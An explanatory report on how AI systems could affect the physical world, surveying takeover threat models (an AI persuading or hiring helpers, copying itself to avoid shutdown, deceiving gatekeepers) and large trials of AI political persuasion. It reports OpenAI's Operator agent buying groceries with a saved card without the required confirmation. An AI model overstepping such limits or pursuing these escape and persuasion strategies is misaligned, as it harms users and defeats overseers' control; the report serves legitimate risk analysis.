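# How Advanced AI Could Affect the Physical World: Persuasion, Robots and Automated Industry

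## What does it mean for an AI system to act on the physical world?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces only text or computer code can still change the physical world if a person or machine acts on its output. People can follow its advice or do work it pays for, machines can carry out its commands, and factories can build what it designs. Most arguments about AI catastrophe assume that a system without a body could cause very large physical changes, so they depend heavily on how far such effects could go.

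An AI system can act on the physical world by ordering something that a person then delivers. *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a column in The Washington Post, describes a small example. The AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page, part of a public catalogue of AI failures, dates it to 7 February 2025. The columnist had asked Operator, a tool from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator works by moving a cursor around its own web browser. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart, where it had access to the columnist's saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19 without asking. A tip and four fees brought the bill to $31.43, and a person delivered the eggs. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and conceded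 afterwards that the tool had made a mistake.

Operator produced only clicks and keystrokes. The card payment turned them into a paid job, and somebody picked up a carton. Nobody who handled the order needed to know that software had placed it. In December of the same year, OpenAI (2025) announced a tamer version of this process as a product, which let users shop for Instacart groceries and check out inside ChatGPT.

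Operator was an early AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools such as a browser or a code editor. After each step, an agent uses the result to choose the next one, whereas a plain chatbot stops once it has answered.

Agents have since become much more capable in software, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents inside the company finished 46% on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty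 and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR, finds that the gains are getting harder to measure. The agents' main weakness is judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead more generally, because figures from inside OpenAI and Google show agents doing far less in real work than the benchmark trends imply.

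Much of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than present agents. The term has no settled definition. Here it means an AI system that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a stricter definition, a system superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a level of AGI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of "non-physical tasks". None of these definitions requires a body, so a system could meet all of them and be unable to pick up a cup. The arrival of AGI would therefore not by itself determine what AI systems can do to the physical world.

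### Five channels

A channel is a path by which an AI system's outputs change the physical world. There are five main ones, listed here roughly by how much new hardware they need.

1. Persuading people. The system changes what somebody believes or wants, and that person then acts on it, perhaps without ever thinking of the act as a favour to a machine.
2. Hiring or instructing people. The system offers money or gives directions, and people do the job for the reasons they do other jobs. The eggs arrived this way, and so does the stock of a shop that an AI model manages.
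3. Operating machines that already exist. Pumps, turbines, cars and laboratory instruments take commands from computers. An AI system can send those commands because an owner has connected it, or because it has broken in.
4. Controlling robots. Here the AI model works out the movements themselves, so that one machine can do many jobs. RAND, an American research institute, warns policymakers that millions of robots may one day be a software update away from serving as bodies for hostile AI.
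5. Speeding up industry. The system does the research, design and planning behind production, and the economy turns out more machines, including more robots, in less time.

The ways an AI system can act on the physical world overlap. A self-driving car is both an existing machine and a robot, and an AI system with money could hire people to build whatever it lacked.

### Why arguments about catastrophe need a channel

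Software can do plenty of harm without acting on the physical world, for example to bank accounts and reputations. But an argument that AI systems could cause a catastrophe, by killing people in very large numbers or taking control of the future away from humanity, has to include an account of how computation could have physical effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say in a footnote that their case presupposes that AGI can affect the physical world at least indirectly. They expect it to do so eventually through robots, and until then through people and remote-controlled machines such as drones.

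Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined this step much more closely in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked whether an AI system could exterminate humanity through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, not whether it would ever want to. Each route required physical equipment. For instance, warming the Earth enough to make it uninhabitable would take a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, and someone would have to manufacture them. The team concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following: the objective of exterminating humanity, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating once no people were left to support it.

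Only the first of the four requirements concerns the system's goals, while the rest concern the channels through which it could act. Vermeer was considering human extinction, which would mean killing even the last isolated community, and a lesser catastrophe would require less. For example, a system that wrecked a country's power supply would not need to keep running after its victims died.

### The objection that a program has no hands

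The obvious objection is that a program has no body and people can switch it off. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the fear that very capable AI systems could take over the world. The objection has two parts, and answering one may not answer the other.

The classic account of how an AI without a body could affect the physical world comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the debate. "It is not in the body that the danger lies," he said in an interview about the book, Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014). A superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability, might begin with no direct means of affecting the world and still get people to do its bidding, or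 to give it what it needed to build its own technology. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" such a system might have. With three of them, it could win helpers through social manipulation, take over money and infrastructure by hacking, and earn the funds for everything else through economic productivity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's companion website, they write that an AI system could get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. With internet access, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could also take over robots, and they think it quite possible that companies would voluntarily hand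 over whole fleets of them. They compare such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison overstates the AI system's position a little, since a crime boss usually has an organisation and a reputation for violence before going to prison.

This answer to the "no hands" objection is hard to fault. Amodei's version does not require superintelligence, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met, as the courier with the eggs did. But the answer leaves open how much an AI system could get done this way. Bostrom largely assumes it could do enough, since a system that exceeds the rest of civilisation at persuasion or hacking will find a way more or less by definition. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large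 gain in power, and that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no corresponding dominance.

One way around Davis's argument is to appeal to the number of AI systems there could be. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes AI systems with roughly human abilities. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He asks readers to imagine that many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Whether they could do it depends on the channels they have for acting on the physical world, which the thought experiment takes for granted.

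The objection that people could simply switch the system off is harder to dismiss. Bostrom replies that a capable agent would foresee the attempt and guard against it. He asks where the off-switch for the internet is, and whether the other great apes would fare much better against humans if every human had a switch at the back of the neck. The internet comparison seems weak for an AI model running in a few data centres that its developer controls, and stronger for one that has already spread beyond them. According to an article reposted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he granted that keeping a system off the internet or denying it "physical manipulators such as robotic arms" could help early on. He did not expect this to last, because the system might trick its human gatekeepers.

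An AI system that relies on people to act for it is also vulnerable to them. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Spectator argued that a machine that had to bribe or seduce people would be showing its weakness, since they could still pull the plug. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could copy itself too widely to be shut down. Karnofsky concedes that the threat of unplugging would be an obstacle for hostile AI systems, but expects them to find human allies who would rent servers for them. Those servers would still need electricity. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that every current AI system depends on power plants run by people, so a system that killed everyone tomorrow would probably doom itself as well.

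The word "manipulate" has two meanings in this literature. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that manipulates people. Roboticists use "manipulation" for any work that a machine does on objects, and the manipulators in the 2015 article are mechanical arms. In this report, persuasion means any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication, and manipulation means persuasion that deceives or exploits weaknesses. The report uses "handling" for a machine's work on objects, such as a robot picking up a carton of eggs.

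### Misuse and misalignment

The channels through which an AI system acts on the physical world work the same way regardless of whose aims it is pursuing. Instacart's courier would still have come if a thief with the columnist's password had sent Operator shopping. The channels therefore matter to both misuse and misalignment, which people often discuss separately. Misuse is harm that an AI system causes because a person directs it to, while misalignment is harm that arises because the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system. They set aside a further category, mistakes, in which the system does damage without realising it. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The egg purchase was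 probably a mistake in this sense too.

The two risks can occur together, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself off its developer's servers. Reducing one can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many techniques for making AI systems follow human aims plausibly make them better tools for people with bad aims. Developers therefore need different defences against each, such as restricting who may use a model to prevent misuse and monitoring the model as an untrusted insider to guard against misalignment. Defences at the far end of a channel depend less on which risk is involved. A laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous pathogen protects against both, whether a malicious person or a misaligned system placed the order.

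### Ability, scale and independence

How much a channel could do depends on its ability, scale and independence. Ability is whether an AI system can use the channel to bring about the physical change it is aiming for. Scale is how much it can do and how quickly. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but says the response time of the physical world may limit them. A million agents could order a million cartons of eggs within a minute, but couriers would still have to drive through traffic to deliver them. Independence is whether the channel keeps working if people stop helping, which is a more general form of Vermeer's fourth requirement.

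A channel such as hiring people can pass the test of ability, at least for delivering groceries, and still fail the test of independence completely, because nothing arrives if the couriers stay home. How much that failure matters depends on the harm. A person misusing an AI system to damage a waterworks needs the channel to work only once, and can supply money and physical help. A misaligned system trying to hold power against human opposition would need channels that keep working after people notice and withdraw their help.

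## How much can an AI system change one person's mind or behaviour?

Persuasion, the first of the five channels, is inexpensive to test. The main trials from 2025 and 2026 had more than 100,000 participants in total.

### How a persuasion trial works

Nearly all of these trials share one design. Researchers recruit people online and ask them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a statement, such as "the government should build more prisons". They then randomly assign each person to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group have a text conversation with an AI model instructed to argue for the statement. People in the control group either have no conversation or chat with a model about a nonpolitical topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

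Here are invented ratings for six people:

| Person | Group | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treatment | 30 | 48 |
| B | Treatment | 50 | 58 |
| C | Treatment | 70 | 74 |
| D | Control | 35 | 36 |
| E | Control | 45 | 49 |
| F | Control | 70 | 71 |

The treatment group's average rises from 50 to 60. The control group's average rises from 50 to 52, so some of the treatment group's rise would have happened without persuasion. The effect is the difference between the two final averages, 60 − 52, or 8 percentage points. With thousands of participants, random assignment makes the two groups much alike at the start, and researchers correct statistically for any remaining difference in the first ratings.

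An effect of 8 points does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Person A moved furthest but still leans against the statement, and C agreed with it all along. For an action such as signing a petition, the effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups in the share of people who do it. If 30% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group sign, the effect is 10 points.

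### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, testing 19 models on 707 political issues. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the largest were leading systems of early 2025 such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to complete two exchanges to be paid and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

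The versions of the treatment moved people by 9.4 points on average. AI companies have since replaced all of these models, so the comparisons between versions are now more useful than the average.

Live conversation was more persuasive than written text. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller and concerned American issues, so the British result probably deserves more weight.

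Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points. When they gave a series of open models identical conversational training, so that the models differed in little but size, the same increase added 1.83 points. Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models, which developers train further by methods they do not publish. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which the researchers believed to be considerably larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would add.

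The researchers then tried to train models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations barely made them more persuasive. The researchers had more success with a reward model, a second AI model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the other person. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.63. It raised Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Restrictions on the largest models would therefore not stop someone from getting a persuasive model to misuse.

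Instructions mattered about as much as this training. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two techniques that political scientists regard well did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

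Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Some versions gave the models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and others also included the participant's age, gender, education and party. No method of using this information added more than a point.

The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, its training and its instructions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with the statement.

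### Newer models and human experts

Later models are persuasive too, though their scores are not always comparable with these. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 participants on two American questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. They reduced answers on a five-point scale to yes or no, so their effects are differences in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. These figures tend to look larger than movements on a 0–100 scale and cannot be compared directly with them.

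Campaign adverts are the more useful comparison. On immigration, conversations with the models moved 20.3% of people to the chatbot's side, net of the control group, compared with 13.5% for a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advert, so Chen and colleagues took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The resulting comparison was 5.9% for the advert and 13.6% for the models. The typical conversation involved seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so its advantage may come partly from holding people's attention for longer.

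In the second round, held in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The uncertainty around these averages is wide, but the models ranked in the same order on both questions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with stronger human competition than a one-minute advert. Between October 2025 and May 2026, AI models and human persuaders each tried to change people's minds by text chat, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

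The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to study for about eight hours beforehand. All the human groups except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
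| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI model that had beaten them. The tool also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI model would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by an amount small enough that it could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as high as the AI average.

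These results are strong evidence about typed conversation between strangers but weaker evidence about persuasion in general. The software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Typing is also presumably not what canvassers do best. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators, politicians or someone the listener knows and trusts might do better.

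### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 trials, changes that made a model more persuasive generally made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated more accurate than not. Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to concentrate on facts lowered that share from 78% to 62%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations with the highest expected persuasive effect, the models made 22 claims on average, and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with under six claims and 16% across all conditions.

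False claims do not seem to be what makes AI persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across conditions, false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model told to produce a great many facts may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

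Listeners provide little protection against false claims. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate.

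### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI also change what people do. Its two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. After the conversation, participants could go to the petition's page and sign with their name and email address. People who had talked to a persuading model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

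The effect seemed weaker when the action took more money or effort. In the first experiment, the conversations raised donations by about 5% of the bonus participants had just earned, or 8 pence on average. Participants could also raise money for the campaign by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had the conversations clicked 2.3 more times on average than the control group, but this small difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

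Changes in opinion were a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinion had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). The second experiment compared eight strategies and again found no clear relationship, though eight are too few to rule out a moderate one, especially since their effects on signing were fairly similar. Still, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2.

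Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI system looking for human helpers might therefore do better to find sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

The contest with human experts also tested donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers describe the model as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of about 15 pence is more reliable.

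### Beliefs that people hold firmly

Many participants in these trials had probably never thought much about their assigned issue, whereas voters in a presidential election have usually picked a side. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video adverts typically do. According to Science News, supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved towards the opposing candidate after talking with a model that argued for that candidate.

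Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often have an answer ready for every objection. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in such theories. In a 2026 study by Costello and others, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### How long the effects last

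Most of the change fades, though perhaps not all of it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people in the 2025 trials again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. According to one set of reading notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect in the election trials remained after more than a month.

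The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on giving also faded. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI model or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

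How long a persuasive effect needs to last depends on what the persuader wants. Somebody trying to shift a person's politics would have to keep talking to them, and researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. If the persuader wants a single action, such as making a payment or unlocking a door, the effect needs to last only a few minutes.

### Why the conversations work

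The best-supported explanation is the number of factual claims the models make. In the 2025 trials, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The 2026 contest was a more direct test. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

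This shows that the models' advantage depends on how much they can write and how fast. It doesn't quite show that facts are what persuade people, because slowing the models down changed the messages' length, their pace and the number of claims all at once. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, a possibility the researchers raise.

Chen and colleagues copied the instructions from the 2025 trials but found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts. Those instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had an AI model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with changes of opinion, but urging the person to take a concrete step was strongly associated with them. This may be because models urge action mainly on people who are already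 changing their minds. Still, together with the petition results, the association suggests that the use of facts explains how most models change opinions on policy, but not how they change behaviour.

Tailoring arguments to the individual is the explanation that has worried commentators most, but it has the least support. The case for it is reasonable, because profiling people and writing a separate message for each of them used to be laborious, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that language models may remove that obstacle. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader did no better than untailored ones. Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and the gain in the large British trials was under half a point. These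 studies tested tailoring based on information the model had before it began. Any live conversation also involves some tailoring, because the model answers what the person has just said, and that may be part of why conversation persuades better than a written message. A chatbot might also gather a kind of knowledge over months of private conversation that the models in these studies could not get from a survey form.

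AI systems might also be more persuasive because they don't tire of arguing, but there is little evidence for this. The slowed-down models kept people talking for 6.4 exchanges, almost exactly as long as the unrestricted models and longer than the coached debaters, who managed 4.7. If longer conversations explained the models' advantage, the slowed-down models should have kept some of their lead in persuasion over the debaters, but they kept none. The human persuaders also showed no sign of tiring over successive conversations. Not tiring probably matters more when one system talks to a million people than when it talks to one.

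The remaining factor is trust. Seeming human does not appear to make the models more persuasive, because participants rated the slowed-down models as more human-like but found them less persuasive. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite also found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. Trials between strangers cannot measure the effect of trust that builds up over a long relationship.

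### How far the results carry over to ordinary life

The participants were paid volunteers. Outside a survey, most people would end the conversation long before the seventh exchange, and the researchers behind several of these trials expect attention to be the main obstacle to AI persuasion. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to persuade a whole electorate, but less so for a system whose target already consults it every day at work.

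Participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and in the election trials they knew that the AI model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Such a warning may make people more guarded, in which case secret persuasion would have a larger effect, or it may make them more willing to listen. In the petition trials, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The models still got many more signatures, although the topic was only a petition and people had little reason to be suspicious. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that hiding its purpose while enlisting people was one of the things a hostile system would need to do.

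A subtler problem is that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for more prisons can guess which way the second rating should go. A control group that chats about recycling gets no such hint, so comparing the two groups does not remove the bias. Comparisons between AI models and human persuaders suffer less from it, since both groups get the same hint. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. That seems right, but it is better evidence that the 1.9 points that lasted were real than that the 11 that disappeared were, since those could have reflected either arguments people later forgot or politeness. Signatures and donations are stronger evidence, although a participant can also give a few pence to please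 a researcher.

In each of these trials, a participant heard one persuader argue one side. Public debates usually include an opponent, who can point out a false claim or list just as many facts for the other side. Since the election trials moved people towards whichever candidate the model argued for, two models arguing for opposing candidates might largely cancel each other out. But someone alone with a chatbot hears no opponent, so the one-sided design may be fairly realistic for an AI system trying to enlist a particular person.

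The stakes were also low, because nobody in these experiments risked a job, a friendship or a prison sentence. People presumably resist harder when they have more to lose, so results about getting a signature should not be extrapolated to sabotage. The averages also offer only limited reassurance, because a system that needed one accomplice would not have to persuade the typical person. It could talk to a great many people and use the one who agreed, and average effects are almost no help in estimating how rare that person would be.

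## Does AI persuasion move whole populations?

Someone who wants to win an election or turn a country against a war has to persuade far more people than someone who needs one accomplice. The effect measured in trials is the wrong figure to use here, because researchers measured it on people they had already recruited, whereas a campaign has to find its audience first.

### From a trial to a country

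Some assumed figures show how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose that a conversation moves people by 8 points on the 0–100 scale, that 40% of the change lasts until it matters, and that the persuader manages to hold a full conversation with one adult in ten. The average shift across all adults is then

8 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.32 points.

The 40% is close to the share of the effect that remained a month after the British trials. In the contest with human experts, only about 15% remained after five to ten months, and using that figure reduces the estimated shift to 0.12 points. Neither calculation accounts for persuasion by an opponent.

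If the 8 points were a change in the share of people voting for a candidate, a lasting shift of 0.32 points in a state with 5 million voters would be 16,000 people. If all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 32,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. The persuader would need half a million people to sit through a conversation with a stranger's chatbot. Generating the chatbot's messages would be cheap, but getting that many voters to take part would be hard.

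An assistant that people already use does not have this problem. ChatGPT has about a billion users, five times as many as in 2024, according to New York Times reporting relayed by UA.News' *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Have Strengthened Election Security Against AI-Driven Disinformation* (2026). The table keeps the 8-point effect and changes only who does the persuading and how long the effect lasts. It assumes 60% of adults use the assistant every week.

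| Persuader | Adults reached | Share of the effect that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside campaign | 10% | 40% | 0.32 |
| Assistant that argues only with people who ask about the election | 20% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Assistant that argues once with every user | 60% | 40% | 1.92 |
| Assistant that argues often enough to keep the effect from fading | 60% | 100% | 4.80 |

The last row is fifteen times the first, but it rests on the untested assumption that repeated conversations would keep the effect at full strength. A company that had its assistant argue for one side with every user would also risk discovery, because users can compare answers. The second row is the most realistic. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned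 to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

### What influence operations have achieved

An influence operation is an organised attempt by people who hide their identities to sway public opinion. Several have used commercial AI models, whose developers publish reports on the accounts they ban. OpenAI rates many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In category 1, activity stays on one platform and spreads no further. In category 3, the material has spread to several communities on several platforms, and in category 4, mainstream media have picked it up. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

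No operation in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in 2024, rated higher than category 2, according to The Decoder. The later ratings in the table come from three OpenAI reports published in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

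| Operation | Audience that OpenAI observed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles for African readers | About 3,000 followers on the largest of four Facebook pages; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts from a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per tweet | High 3 |
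| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Little or none | 1 |
| Russian promotion of a dubious think tank | Few views on most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The two highest ratings went to operations that hardly anyone followed on social media. They reached category 4 because editors printed their articles. Many of the African pieces carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. ChatGPT wrote the text, but the operation reached readers through real newspapers.

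The Rybar case comes closest to an experiment. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. This comparison covers only two tweets, and their wording differed. But the same model wrote both from the same prompt, so the size of the existing audience seems to have mattered far more than anything the model did.

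Anthropic found a longer-term operation, apparently a commercial service with political clients in several countries. The operators used Claude to maintain consistent personas and to decide when each should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic reports that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this doesn't show whether the accounts' owners changed their beliefs. The operators were aiming for long-term engagement rather than viral posts, and none went viral. This is the most worrying of the published cases because the software handled the building of relationships as well as the writing.

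These reports are incomplete because a developer sees only the operations that use its own models and publishes only the ones it catches. The February report describes an operation that OpenAI mostly missed. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. Even so, the campaign did badly wherever OpenAI could trace it. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts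 within days.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

According to PolitiFact, AI played no outsized role in spreading misinformation during the 2024 American election, because most of those responsible kept to older methods such as passing off real pictures as something else. Many people had expected AI to upend the election. A month before the vote, OpenAI reported in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that it had seen no evidence of its models giving groups spreading misinformation a meaningful breakthrough in building viral audiences.

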